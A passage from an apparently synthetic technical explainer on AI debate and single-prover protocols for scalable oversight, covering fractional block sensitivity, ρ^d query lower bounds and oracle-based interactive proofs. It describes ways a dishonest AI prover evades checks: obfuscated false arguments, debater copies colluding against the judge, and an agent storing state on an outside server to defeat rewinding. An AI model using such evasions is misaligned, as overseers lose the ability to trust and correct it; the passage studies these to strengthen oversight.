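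If he picks each subclaim with probability 25%, he catches a false claim about the trial only a quarter of the time. He should instead pick the trial with probability 40% and each smaller study with probability 20%. This gives him a 40% chance of catching Alice whether the problem is the trial or two of the smaller studies, and no other probabilities guarantee him more.

Fractional block sensitivity extends this calculation to any aggregator. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims for which reversing all of Alice's answers would change the aggregator's result. In the example, the trial alone is a sensitive block, and so is any pair of smaller studies. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight t(i) of zero or more and solves a linear program, a problem in which both the goal and the constraints are simple sums:

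minimize the sum of all t(i), such that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

In the example, the trial gets a weight of 1 and each smaller study gets a weight of 1/2, for a total of 2.5. This total is the fractional block sensitivity. Bob picks each subclaim with probability equal to its weight t(i) divided by the total, so he picks the trial with probability 40% and each smaller study with probability 20%.

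A second linear program describes how well Alice can hide her errors. It gives a weight w(S) of zero or more to each sensitive block S:

maximize the sum of all w(S), such that for every subclaim, the weights of the blocks that contain it add up to at most 1.

Here the trial's block gets a weight of 1 and each pair of smaller studies gets a weight of 1/2, so the total is again 2.5. If Alice randomly chooses which block to lie about, with probabilities proportional to these weights, each subclaim has at most a 40% chance of being false. Bob therefore has at most a 40% chance of picking a false one.

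The two totals are always equal, by the duality theorem of linear programming. Li and colleagues define fractional block sensitivity using the program over blocks, and Bob's program is the dual of that program. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the program over blocks as packing blocks, and its dual as hitting every block with as little weight as possible.

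None of this mathematics is new. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan studied both programs in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013), and Aaronson's *Quantum Certificate Complexity* analyzes a verifier who checks each bit with its own fixed probability and rejects after any disagreement. The robustness condition in *How to Avoid Debate* is a special case in which every answer has the same weight.

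### The majority of 99 papers

In Li and colleagues' main example, a claim holds if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of them do. A majority is 50, so if the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. By symmetry, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17. The other 33 get a weight of zero, because Alice has already counted them against her own claim. The total is

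66/17 ≈ 3.9,

and it approaches 4 if the number of papers grows while two thirds of them support the claim.

Now suppose that whether a paper is correct also depends on a majority of 99 subclaims, and that each of those depends on 99 more. The tree then has 99³ = 970,299 final claims. Bob's chance of moving from a false claim to another false claim is at least 17/66 at each split, so he reaches a false final claim with probability at least

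(17/66)³ ≈ 1/59.

On average, Bob needs at most about 59 runs to catch Alice once, because she can't keep her error in one place. To support one false claim at the top, she needs 17 false answers below it, another 17 below each of those, and so on. This leads to at least 4,913 false final claims among the 287,496 that Bob might reach.

Other arguments about 99 subclaims give very different numbers:

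| Alice's argument | False answers needed if she is wrong | Fractional block sensitivity | Average runs to catch her at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most papers must support the claim, and all 99 do | 50 of 99 | 2.0 | 8 |
| Most must support it, and 66 do | 17 of 66 | 3.9 | 59 |
| Most must support it, and 55 do | 6 of 55 | 9.2 | 770 |
| Most must support it, and 50 do | 1 of 50 | 50 | 125,000 |
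| All 99 subclaims must be true, and they are | 1 of 99 | 99 | 970,299 |

Alice also has to answer 99 subclaims at each of the three splits, or 297 per run. Over 59 runs she gives about 17,500 answers, still far fewer than the number of final claims.

The last row shows why long deductive proofs gain nothing. When a proof needs every step, ρ equals q, so the number of runs equals the number of final claims. Splitting the proof differently doesn't help. For a proof with about 1,000 steps, a single split into 1,000 subclaims takes 1,000 runs, and ten rounds of splitting every claim in two take 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

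Showing that a proof is wrong takes much less work. If Alice says that step 17 is false, only reversing that answer could make the proof correct. The fractional block sensitivity is then 1, and Bob always continues with step 17. But Alice has to know which step is false, and in an obfuscated argument neither debater knows this.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring the debaters to write computer-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims, and using debate only for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. This would work well if most arguments divided cleanly into these two kinds of claims, but they call that an optimistic hope.

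### The rules and the two proofs

Everyone agrees in advance on an aggregator, the number of splits d and a limit ρ on fractional block sensitivity. The debate then goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her claim into q subclaims and answers each of them. If the aggregator, applied to these answers, doesn't give the answer she has already stated, she loses.
3. Bob solves his linear program for her answers. If the total is more than ρ, she loses.
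4. Otherwise, Bob draws a subclaim with the odds from the linear program. Alice's answer to it becomes the new claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4.
5. After d splits, a person judges the last claim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer.

The aggregator may also reject a split, for example if it isn't obvious that the subclaims settle the claim. The theorems assume that whenever it accepts a split, the subclaims do settle the claim.

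Completeness is easy to prove. Suppose Alice can find splits that stay within the limit ρ and can answer every subclaim correctly. Then her answers are always consistent, Bob's calculation never gives more than ρ, and the person agrees with her at the end. She therefore wins every run, whatever Bob does.

For soundness, suppose Alice's current claim is false. The aggregator would give the correct result if all her answers to the subclaims were correct, so correcting her false answers would change the result. Those false answers therefore form a sensitive block, and their weights add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

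That answer is now the claim under debate, and the same reasoning applies to the next split. After d splits,

P(Alice loses) ≥ 1/ρ × 1/ρ × … × 1/ρ = ρ^(−d).

This holds even if Alice has unlimited computing power, and Bob never needs to know whether any of her answers are true.

A lying Alice still wins most single runs, about 98% of them in the example with 66 papers and three splits. The judge therefore has to repeat the debate and rule against her if she loses even once. In the example, 268 runs catch her with probability 99%. In general, for questions of length n, on the order of ρ^d log n runs make the chance of missing a false answer very small. Repetition takes more time but doesn't hurt an honest Alice, because she never loses a run.

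The number of runs also matters for training. On some questions, Alice may have no robust argument for the correct answer. If she answers correctly, she loses in step 3, but if she invents 66 supporting papers, she wins 98% of single runs. Training on single runs would reward her for lying on these questions. With 268 runs per question, lying would succeed only 1% of the time.

Treating one loss as decisive is also very strict for a real judge. In the model, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and Alice can predict it perfectly. If a person unexpectedly disagreed with an honest Alice on 1% of final claims, she would survive all 268 runs only about 7% of the time. The judge would instead have to compare how often she loses with how often a liar would, which could take many more runs.

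Each run ends with one human judgment, but a small change to the rules could avoid most of these judgments. Bob could query the oracle himself about the last claim of each run and call on the person only when he finds that the claim is false. In practice, he would then have to predict human judgments, so a simple program could no longer play his part.

### What improves on prover-estimator debate

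The table compares the two protocols.

| | Prover-estimator debate, July 2026 | Li and colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Soundness** | On average over many questions | For each question |
| **Bob's strategy** | Depends on Alice's | The same against every Alice |
| **Who picks the next subclaim** | Alice | Bob, at random |
| **Bob's work in one debate** | A circuit that grows with 2^(3q)/η² | One linear program per split |
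| **Number of debates** | On the order of ρ^d for a useful training signal | On the order of ρ^d to catch a false answer |

The first row matters most for rare but serious failures. If Alice hides a security flaw on a single question, repeating the debate on that question is enough to catch her.

Li and colleagues can claim dominant strategies instead of a Stackelberg equilibrium because of the second row. Bob doesn't need to study a fixed Alice before he plays, since his odds depend only on the aggregator and the answers she has just given. Playing these odds gives him a minimum chance of success that no dishonest Alice can reduce, and enough repetition turns that chance into near certainty. It is not his best reply to every Alice, however. If he knows that she invented a particular paper, he should go straight to it.

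Because an honest Bob needs no knowledge of the subject, an ordinary computer program could play him. This removes one possible source of failure, since Guan and Hou found that agents trained on prover-estimator games sometimes exploited the estimator's weaknesses. It also makes the protocol less like a debate, because Irving and colleagues wanted a knowledgeable opponent who points out flaws, whereas this Bob makes random checks. A knowledgeable Bob could do better than the theorem guarantees, but the theorem doesn't quantify the improvement.

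Bob needs much less computation even in the small example from earlier, with six splits into five subclaims and ρ = 2. In the proof for prover-estimator debate, his circuit had more than 500 million gates. In this protocol, he needs at most 2⁶ = 64 runs on average to catch a lie, and each linear program has at most 31 blocks.

This work at least partly answers several open questions listed in the July 2026 revision of the prover-estimator paper. One was whether the guarantee has to be an average, and the new protocol shows that it doesn't. Another was whether stability is necessary. The lower bound shows that, with only queries to human judgment, a protocol needs stability to avoid searching most of a given tree.

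A third question was how small Bob's circuit can be when ρ is constant. The lower bound settles a related question about the number of queries, but it leaves open the size of the circuit in the original protocol. It also leaves open the question's counterpart in fine-grained complexity theory, which concerns exact running times without an oracle.

### Can Bob solve his linear program?

Li and colleagues' theorems limit Alice's running time but not Bob's. His linear program has only q weights but a constraint for every sensitive block. Ten subclaims give at most 1,023 blocks, but when Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, about 2.5 quadrillion blocks contain exactly 17 of those papers.

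In this example, symmetry gives the answer immediately. More generally, some methods solve such programs without listing the constraints, as long as they have a fast way to find a constraint that the current weights violate. Bob therefore needs a way to find the lightest sensitive block and check whether it weighs less than 1. For a majority vote, he can sort the 66 papers by weight and add up the 17 lightest.

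How hard this is depends on the aggregator. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied the case where all weights are equal. To measure how hard a model is to explain, they asked how many inputs one has to flip to change its output. An algorithm can answer this in polynomial time for decision trees and for weighted votes with a threshold. For neural networks with hidden layers, the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP.

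Unequal weights make weighted votes harder too, because Bob has to find the lightest set of subclaims with enough votes. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is also NP-hard in general but easy when every subclaim has a small whole number of votes.

If the aggregator can be any logical formula, Bob's check can be as hard as deciding whether some input makes a formula true, which is an NP-complete problem. Suppose the aggregator outputs "yes" if at least one of five copies of a formula is true, where each copy has its own subclaims, and Alice's answers make all five false. If some input makes the formula true, there are five separate ways to change the result, so the fractional block sensitivity is at least 5. If no input does, nothing can change the result, so the value is 0. If Bob could always tell whether the value is above 4, he could therefore solve the NP-complete problem.

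Li and colleagues assume that the aggregator is a "rather simple and efficient algorithm". The formula in this example is also easy to evaluate, but the parties need an aggregator whose lightest sensitive block is easy to find too. Majority votes and small decision trees qualify. A neural network trained to weigh evidence might be a more natural model of human reasoning, but with one, Bob might be unable to tell whether Alice's argument is robust.

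### Why other protocols can't do much better

The proof of the lower bound treats Bob and the judge as a single checker. The checker sees the entire tree of subclaims, can exchange any number of messages with Alice, and may query the human-judgment oracle m times, choosing each query based on earlier answers. This makes the checker's task easier than in a real debate, so any limit on the checker also applies to debate.

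Take the three-level tree with 66 supporting papers, and suppose that Alice's claim is true. The proof constructs a second world in which the claim is false but the checker is unlikely to notice:

1. For each final claim, note the probability that the checker queries it in the first world. These probabilities add up to at most m.
2. Choose 17 of the 66 true subclaims at random, then 17 of the 66 true subclaims below each of those, and so on down to the final claims. Reversing the 4,913 final answers chosen this way makes the main claim false.
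3. Each final claim has at most a 1/59 chance of being in this set. On average, the checker therefore makes at most m/59 queries inside the set, and at least one choice of the set does no worse than the average.
4. Let the second world differ from the first only in that set. Alice behaves in the second world exactly as she would in the first.

The checker can tell the two worlds apart only if it queries one of the reversed answers, which happens with probability at most m/59 if it makes m queries. With ten queries, its chances of accepting the true claim and the false one differ by at most about 17 percentage points.

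For other trees, the second linear program supplies the random choice in step 2. If every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, the two chances differ by at most m/ρ^d. A checker that makes a mistake with probability at most ε in either world therefore needs

m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

queries. For the 66 papers and a 1% error rate, this is 58 queries, compared with 268 in the protocol. For a fixed error rate the two differ only by a constant factor. Li and colleagues point out that the work of Gilmer and colleagues on composed functions already implies a bound of the same order for randomized queries. Their own version also covers conversations with Alice and limits the checker's advantage for every m.

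The bound's most important assumption is that human judgment is a black box, so the checker can't infer one answer from another or rule out any pattern of errors in advance. If it knew, for example, that papers from the same laboratory were either all reliable or all unreliable, it might need far fewer queries. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires relaxing this assumption.

The final questions must also all be different. If 99 subclaims end in the same question to a person, one query settles all of them, however sensitive the aggregator is.

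The theorem also assumes that the tree is fixed. Li and colleagues call their protocol optimal for each individual instance, but the theorem covers only one given tree. A claim supported by a bare majority of papers, 50 of 99, might also follow from a single decisive trial, and the bound for the first argument doesn't apply to the work of checking the second.

The upper and lower bounds also match only if all the splits are about equally sensitive, because the protocol requires every split's sensitivity to be at most ρ and the lower bound requires it to be at least ρ. If the first split has a sensitivity of 50 and the next two have a sensitivity of 2, the theorems as stated give up to 125,000 runs for the protocol and a lower bound of about 8 queries. Setting a separate limit for each level closes this gap, because both proofs multiply the sensitivities level by level and give about 50 ×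 2 × 2 = 200.

The bound counts Bob's queries and the judge's together, so it doesn't limit human work separately. Doubly-efficient debate can settle the same tree with a single human judgment, but Bob then has to check all q^d final claims.

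## Limits of black-box human judgment, and proofs with a single prover

The ρ^d lower bound depends on treating human judgment as a black box, as do all earlier theorems about debate. This assumption is also the main theoretical reason for having two debaters. In ordinary computation, a single untrusted AI system could convince a judge of the answer to any PSPACE question without an opponent, but the proof fails once the computation includes questions to a person. In 2026, researchers found two kinds of computation for which one AI system is enough even with such questions.

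### Proofs that survive an oracle

A proof relativizes if it stays valid when every party has access to the same oracle. The proof that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE relativizes. Suppose Alice claims that a person would find some warning-label wording clear on any medicine. She picks a wording, Bob picks a medicine, and the judge asks the person whether that wording is clear on that medicine. The game works as it does for quantified formulas, however the person decides what is clear.

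Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time judge who flips coins can settle any PSPACE question by questioning one prover, even if the prover lies and has unlimited computing power. This theorem is known as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for "interactive proofs". The proof works by rewriting the question as a polynomial, which can also be evaluated at numbers other than 0 and 1.

For a small example, suppose Alice claims that three of the four combinations of x and y make "x or y" true. The formula becomes

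p(x, y) = x + y − xy,

which is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The judge then questions her like this:

1. Alice sends the polynomial s(x) = p(x, 0) + p(x, 1), which is x + 1. The judge checks that s(0) + s(1) = 3.
2. The judge picks a random number for x, say 5. Alice now has to defend the claim that p(5, 0) + p(5, 1) = 6.
3. She sends t(y) = p(5, y), which is 5 − 4y. The judge checks that t(0) + t(1) = 6.
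4. The judge picks a random number for y, say 7, and checks that t(7) and p(5, 7) are both −23.

If Alice claims that there are four combinations, she must send a false polynomial in the first step, because the true one adds up to three. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at a random x her polynomial almost certainly gives a false value, which she must then defend. If all arithmetic is modulo 101, her lie succeeds at most about 2% of the time. With 50 variables there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, but the judge needs only 50 rounds. The proof for quantified formulas is similar, with extra steps that keep the polynomials short.

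An oracle makes the last step difficult. Suppose a person's opinion replaces "x or y", where x is 1 if a study had a control group, y is 1 if its sample was large, and each is otherwise 0. The person can judge each of the four kinds of study, but can't judge x = 5 and y = 7 because those values don't describe a study. A polynomial matches the person's four answers, but the judge needs all four to compute it at (5, 7). If each study had 50 such features, the judge would need 2⁵⁰ answers.

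A different proof wouldn't help, because IP = PSPACE is false for some oracles. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) trace this result to 1994 in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. They note that the theorem holds if the parties may query a low-degree polynomial that extends the oracle. This property, called algebrization, is weaker than holding for every oracle.

### Does human judgment have readable code?

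UK AISI's alignment team offers a heuristic, quoted in *How to Avoid Debate*, that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize." The team allows for exceptions when a stronger checker than a person is available. The argument for the heuristic is that the judges are people, and nobody can write a person down as a circuit. Guan and colleagues add that nobody knows what abilities future AI systems will have, so a guarantee should hold for any oracle.

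How far the heuristic applies depends on what counts as reading the code of human judgment. Reading written criteria clearly counts, but a computer can apply only some of them. In the caffeine review, it can apply "at least six weeks" but not "a clear flaw". Developers can leave less to black-box judgment by replacing vague criteria with precise ones, but the precise criteria may no longer match what people care about.

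Reward models, which developers already train to predict how a person would rate an output, are a harder case. In one sense, such a model has readable code, because it is a long but fully visible list of arithmetic operations. If it replaces the human judge, the whole task becomes ordinary computation. Bob could then point to a single wrong multiplication inside the model, and a lone prover could use methods that don't relativize.

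But the proof would then be about the model's answers, and the only way to check that people would give the same answers is to ask them. Suppose the model agrees with people 99% of the time and a task needs 1,000 judgments. About ten of the model's answers will be wrong if the questions are typical, and perhaps many more if Alice can steer the task toward questions the model gets wrong. A perfect proof about the model is therefore very useful if the result would survive 50 wrong judgments, but not if a single one could reverse it.

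UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* divides the problem in a similar way. It treats the judges' training as part of the computation that debate is supposed to check, and still treats people as an oracle, usually at the leaves of the tree. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also lists "good human input" as a condition separate from a solution to obfuscated arguments.

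The heuristic is therefore sound for the part of a task that only people can settle, but it doesn't require every part of a protocol to relativize. The new single-prover protocols make use of this.

### Why one prover can't handle every oracle

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves that no single-prover protocol can work efficiently for all computations with an oracle. "ROM" stands for the random oracle model, in which every party can query the same random function. In a succinct argument, the judge does much less work than the computation itself takes, and the protocol only has to be secure against provers with realistic computing power.

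For example, suppose a computation asks the oracle 1,000 questions and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. The judge can exchange any number of messages with Alice but can ask the oracle only 100 questions. Then there is at least one question that the judge has at most a 10% chance of asking.

As in the proof of the ρ^d lower bound, suppose the oracle's answer to this question were flipped and Alice behaved as if nothing had changed. The judge would notice only by asking that question, so a judge who always accepts honest proofs would accept this false one at least 90% of the time.

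Cryptography can't prevent this, because Alice runs the honest program with one answer changed and doesn't have to break the cryptography. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob could ask all 1,000 questions himself and point the judge to the changed answer.

### Computations that survive some wrong answers

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi get around the impossibility result by restricting the computation. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

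Suppose a claim holds if more than half of 1,000 studies are sound, but only 400 are. To make the claim look true, Alice has to misstate at least 101 answers. If she misstates 101 and the judge checks 20 answers at random, all 20 will be correct about 12% of the time. With 44 checks, the chance that all are correct falls below 1%. These percentages would be the same for a million studies, of which 400,000 are sound.

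Spot checks work only if Alice can't change her answers after she learns which ones the judge will check. The judge also has to know that her answers really lead to her result. The simplest of the protocols ensures both:

1. Alice runs the computation and lists every question to the oracle along with its answer. She sends the judge a short fingerprint of the list, which she computes with a cryptographic hash function.
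2. She proves that a list with this fingerprint leads to her result. For this step, she and the judge use Kilian's protocol, a method from 1992 for checking long computations with short messages.
3. The judge picks 2/ε random entries. Alice reveals them and shows that they match the fingerprint, and the judge puts the same questions to the oracle.

The second step doesn't involve the oracle, because its answers are now ordinary data in a list. The proof can therefore look inside the computation without looking inside the person. If Alice's result is wrong, more than a share ε of the list must be wrong, and the judge misses every wrong entry with probability at most

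(1 − ε)^(2/ε) ≤ 1/e² ≈ 14%.

The definition of robustness also covers computations in which one answer determines the next question. An answer counts as wrong only if it is wrong for the question actually asked. If the first judgment in a review decides which of two sets of studies to read, a wrong answer leads to the wrong set, but correct answers about those studies still count as correct. A single decisive judgment can therefore make a computation fragile, even if the computation includes thousands of other questions.

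The table lists the four main results, where ℓ is the number of questions to the oracle, n is the length of the input and D is the number of layers in the circuit. The oracle questions form d levels, and each may depend only on answers from earlier levels. The first two protocols have an error of at most 2^(−σ). The table omits logarithmic factors and, in the last two rows, factors that depend on the cryptography.

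| Computation | Secure against | Oracle queries by the judge | Rounds | Judge's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions fixed in advance | Any Alice | σ/ε | D | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, questions may depend on earlier answers | Any Alice | σd/ε | dD | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, questions may depend on earlier answers | Polynomial-time Alice | 1/ε | Constant | 1/ε + n |
| Any, but the oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Polynomial-time Alice | 1 | Logarithmic | n |

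The first two protocols don't need a hash function. Alice never sends her list, and the judge asks her for a few entries at the end. The judge also has to know that she is reporting the right questions. If the questions depend only on the input, an ordinary interactive proof can show this. If they depend on earlier answers, the protocol has to work backward one level at a time. Alice sends a checksum for each level at the start so that she can't switch between several lists that are all nearly correct.

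The judge's work takes much longer without cryptography. With a million human judgments, ε = 1% and 1,000 layers, εℓD is ten million, or ten times the number of judgments in the whole task. The protocol still saves human work, but it may not save much computation.

The spot checks also have to be unpredictable, because if Alice can work out which answers the judge will look up, she can get those right and lie about the others. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) proves that, even for robust computations, Alice can't replace the conversation with a written certificate that anyone can verify by fixed public rules and with few oracle queries. The theorem assumes that any shared random string is much shorter than the input and that Alice may choose the input after seeing the string. It holds for certificates of any length.

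It is unclear how many real tasks are robust. Chen, Kalai and Xi think many could be made robust, for example by asking several people the same question, but they leave testing this to future work.

### Oracles that are polynomials

The second case leaves the computation unrestricted but requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial, so the method behind IP = PSPACE can be used again.

Alice encodes her list as two polynomials. G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second and so on, and F(1), F(2) and the rest are the answers. She commits to both polynomials and proves that they lead to her result. The judge then picks a random number u, has Alice reveal G(u) and F(u), and makes a single query to check that

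F(u) = O(G(u)).

If even one answer on the list is wrong, F and O(G) are different low-degree polynomials, so they agree at very few points. With a billion questions, an oracle of degree 100 and about 2¹²⁸ possible values for u, the chance of missing the error is about 3 in 10²⁸, as long as Alice can't break the cryptography. The encoding spreads one error over almost every point, so robustness isn't needed.

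G(u) is usually a point like (5, 7) in the earlier example, not a question anyone would ask. The theorem assumes that the oracle can answer at such points, but a person can't. Irving excluded a similar encoding from prover-estimator debate by requiring that Alice be able to answer every subclaim.

A public database is a better fit, because a standard construction turns any database into a low-degree polynomial. But someone the judge trusts still has to evaluate that polynomial at G(u), which in general requires reading the entire database. Chen, Kalai and Xi see the result as a first step toward oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn. A large neural network isn't a low-degree polynomial, so the result wouldn't automatically apply to a trained model of a human judge.

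### Rewinding the prover

Guan, Kalai, Xi and colleagues let the judge save an AI model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another, which a judge can't do with a person. Barnes and Christiano let debaters question saved copies of each other for a similar reason.

Here Alice computes her list of answers in an encoded form and keeps it in memory. The judge asks for one entry, rewinds her to the moment she finished the list, and asks for the next. Because she doesn't remember the earlier questions, she can't adjust her answers to them. This has the same effect as the fingerprint, but without cryptography.

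After reading the circuit once, the judge needs time roughly proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/ε, and makes on the order of 1/ε oracle queries. An honest Alice does work roughly proportional to the circuit's size. Guan and colleagues require the computation to be robust only on the input in question, while the 2026 protocols of Chen, Kalai and Xi need robustness on every input. The difference matters even for a majority vote over 1,000 studies, which is robust when 400 are sound but not when 500 are.

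An experiment tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a classifier that takes only six pixels and outputs whether they look like a given digit, and the computation was a majority vote over many random selections of six pixels. The number of questions to the oracle ranged from 256 to about 67 million, but the judge needed a median of only about 76. For the largest computation, the judge took about an eighth as long as a direct run, while Alice took about 60 times as long.

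The experiment shows that the protocol runs and that the number of queries stays flat, as the theorem predicts. It provides little evidence about human judgment, because a vote over random views of one image is unusually robust. If the spot checks account for the whole error rate of 2⁻⁴⁰, 76 checks are enough only if changing the result would require about 30% of the answers to be wrong. The researchers could also have read the classifier's code, so the experiment shows that treating a trained model as a black box can be a practical choice.

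Rewinding fails if Alice can store information somewhere that the judge doesn't reset. For example, an AI agent that can write to an outside server could record each question there. The judge therefore needs full control of the machine and its connections, which is easier when the model answers questions in isolation than when it has to search the web.

### The dispute over truthful debaters

Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate relies on two equally capable AI systems, one of which is truthful. Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when developers don't know whether they can trust any AI system.

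Researchers who work on debate see honesty as a consequence of the rules. One debater's loss is the other's gain, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's lies even if it doesn't care about the truth.

The theorems show that Bob can beat a lying Alice, and the incentives give us reason to expect that he will. But two copies of one model might instead learn to cooperate against the judge, and no theorem about debate rules this out. A single-prover protocol avoids this problem because its soundness does not depend on Alice's incentives.

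The objection about equal ability applies to prover-estimator debate but not to doubly-efficient debate, which works even when the dishonest debater is far more powerful than the honest one. Irving accepts that prover-estimator debate needs a "B knows what A knows" invariant.

The objection is weakest against the protocol of Li and colleagues. A simple program can play Bob, so the judge could run that program instead of a second AI system. The protocol would then also be a single-prover proof, and the two approaches would differ mainly in which computations they cover and how much Alice has to write out.

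| | Doubly-efficient debate, fixed answers | Li and colleagues | One prover, robust computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent** | An AI system that finds the wrong step | A simple program is enough | None |
| **Condition on the task** | People could check every step | Each split has low sensitivity | The result survives a share ε of wrong answers |
| **What the parties agree on at the start** | The instructions, or a way to check a plan | A rule for combining subclaims | The full computation |
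| **Alice's work** | The whole record | Only the subclaims on the paths that Bob picks | The whole record and a proof about it |
| **Human judgments** | 1 | On the order of ρ^d | On the order of 1/ε |

Li and colleagues call their framework and the single-prover framework of Chen, Kalai and Xi incomparable. Li and colleagues let Alice decide during the debate how to split a claim, while the single-prover framework needs a circuit that everyone knows from the start. A research question that nobody has a method for doesn't come with such a circuit, and Chen, Kalai and Xi list this case among their open problems. However, a circuit can combine its judgments in any way that keeps the result robust, while Li and colleagues need a rule simple enough for everyone to agree on and reuse at every split.

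## Open questions that can be stated as theorems

Several open questions about debate can be stated precisely enough to prove or refute. Each includes an assumption about the judge or the debaters, and a different assumption can change the answer.

### Can a protocol beat ρ^d?

Li and colleagues ask whether a protocol could get past their lower bound by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or by exploiting the limits on her computing power. Stated in full, the question is whether there are a protocol and a constant c < 1 that meet three conditions for every black-box judge:

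- If a claim is true, and an efficient Alice can split it d times with sensitivity at most ρ and answer every subclaim, she wins with probability at least 2/3 against every Bob.
- For every efficient Alice, there is a Bob about as powerful as she is who beats her with probability at least 2/3 on every false claim.
- Alice, Bob and the judge together ask the human-judgment oracle at most on the order of ρ^(cd) questions.

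If Bob could always tell true subclaims from false ones, the old recursive debate would be enough, because he would pick a false subclaim at each split and a person would judge one claim at the end. The hard case is when Bob knows that the main claim is false but doesn't know where the error is.

The published lower bound doesn't cover this case. Its proof merges Bob and the judge into a single checker, and a checker that already knew the answer wouldn't need any queries. In a debate, however, the judge can't simply believe Bob, and this is enough to repair the proof. Compare two worlds:

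1. Alice's claim is true, and she argues honestly. Bob pretends to know that it is false.
2. The claim is false, because a random set of final answers is different. Bob really knows that it is false, but both debaters behave exactly as in the first world.

The judge must rule for Alice in the first world and for Bob in the second, which is possible only if one of the three parties asks the oracle about a changed answer. In the example with 66 supporting papers and three splits, each question has at most a 1/59 chance of being about one. The three parties therefore still need on the order of ρ^d questions.

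If Bob can recognize false subclaims for the first k splits, the same reasoning gives ρ^(d−k). He can match this by choosing false subclaims for k splits and picking at random afterward:

| Where Bob can recognize false subclaims | Average runs to catch Alice |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59 |
| At the first split | 15 |
| At the first two splits | 4 |
| At all three splits | 1 |

Limiting Alice's computing power doesn't help either. In the second world, she only has to argue as if there were no errors, which takes no more computation than arguing honestly. Obfuscated arguments take so little computation because the debater making them doesn't need to know where the errors are. The answer therefore appears to be no when the judge is completely unknown and the guarantee must cover every question.

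A guarantee that holds on average might still be possible. Brown-Cohen and Irving's idea of exposing Alice's bluffs suggests a candidate protocol:

1. Alice answers a subclaim, for example by saying that a number N has no factor in some interval.
2. Bob prepares ten similar questions with answers that he knows. He can multiply primes of his own and ask about an interval that contains one of them.
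3. Eleven fresh copies of Alice, which have not seen the debate, each get one of the questions. They may answer "don't know".
4. Alice loses if a copy answers a prepared question wrongly, or if the copy with the real question doesn't repeat her answer.

If N is prime, an honest Alice passes. Her copies can run a primality test on N, and they answer "don't know" for Bob's products. If N is a product of two large primes, the copies can't tell it from Bob's numbers. Suppose they say "no factor" about such numbers with probability p. Alice then survives with probability

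p × (1 − p)¹⁰,

which is never more than about 3.5%. Bob catches her without finding a factor of N.

The lower-bound proof fails here because Alice can no longer behave exactly the same in both worlds unless her copies can recognize N among similar numbers. An Alice designed for one particular N could store it, which takes only 2,048 bits for RSA-2048, and would pass the test. The protocol could therefore work only on average over many questions, against an Alice who can't store them all.

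It also requires an honest Alice who always recognizes when she doesn't know something, and a Bob who can prepare convincing questions. Obfuscated arguments cause trouble here too, by making the second requirement hard to meet. In the physics debates, Bob would have needed an argument with a flaw he knew about that looked just like an argument with a flaw nobody could find, and nobody has a general method for constructing such arguments.

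The answer to the average version would be yes if someone proved that Bob can prepare such questions for a broad class of problems, and no if someone proved a lower bound that holds on average, even against an Alice with limited memory. The modeling choice is whether Alice may be designed for the question at hand.

### Which partial knowledge of the judge would help?

Let 𝒪 be the set of judges that the parties consider possible. For which sets 𝒪 is there a protocol that needs only on the order of ρ^(cd) queries, with c < 1, for every judge in 𝒪?

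Results are known for the two extreme choices of 𝒪. The ρ^d bound applies if 𝒪 contains every function, and the single-prover protocol in *How to Avoid Debate* needs one query if 𝒪 contains only low-degree polynomials. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment, but they think a weaker assumption might be enough.

Some weaker assumptions help a little. Suppose the 66 supporting papers come from six laboratories with 11 papers each, and everyone knows that each laboratory's papers are either all sound or all unsound. If Alice's claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 papers, which means she is wrong about at least two laboratories. Bob then has a 1/3 chance of catching her by picking a laboratory at random, compared with about 1/4 before. Over three such splits, he needs 27 runs on average to catch her instead of 59.

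Other knowledge helps only once it passes a threshold. Suppose a model predicts people's answers to all 970,299 final questions in the tree and, if its predictions are right, the main claim is true, with 66 of 99 subclaims true at every split. The claim can be false only if at least 4,913 of the predictions, about 0.51%, are wrong. If everyone knows that the model is wrong about at most 0.5% of these questions, the claim must be true, and there is no need to ask a person any of them. If the model could be wrong about 1%, Alice can hide her errors just as well as before, and Bob needs 59 runs again.

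The limit on the model's errors must also hold for this particular tree, whose subclaims Alice chooses.

Chen, Kalai and Xi ask whether their single-prover protocols extend to oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn, a related question that is still open. A protocol for a set 𝒪 that plausibly includes real people would be a major advance, and a lower bound close to ρ^d for such a set would rule it out. The choice of 𝒪 is the modeling choice, because no theorem about 𝒪 applies to a judge outside it.

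### Does Bob's work have to grow exponentially with q?

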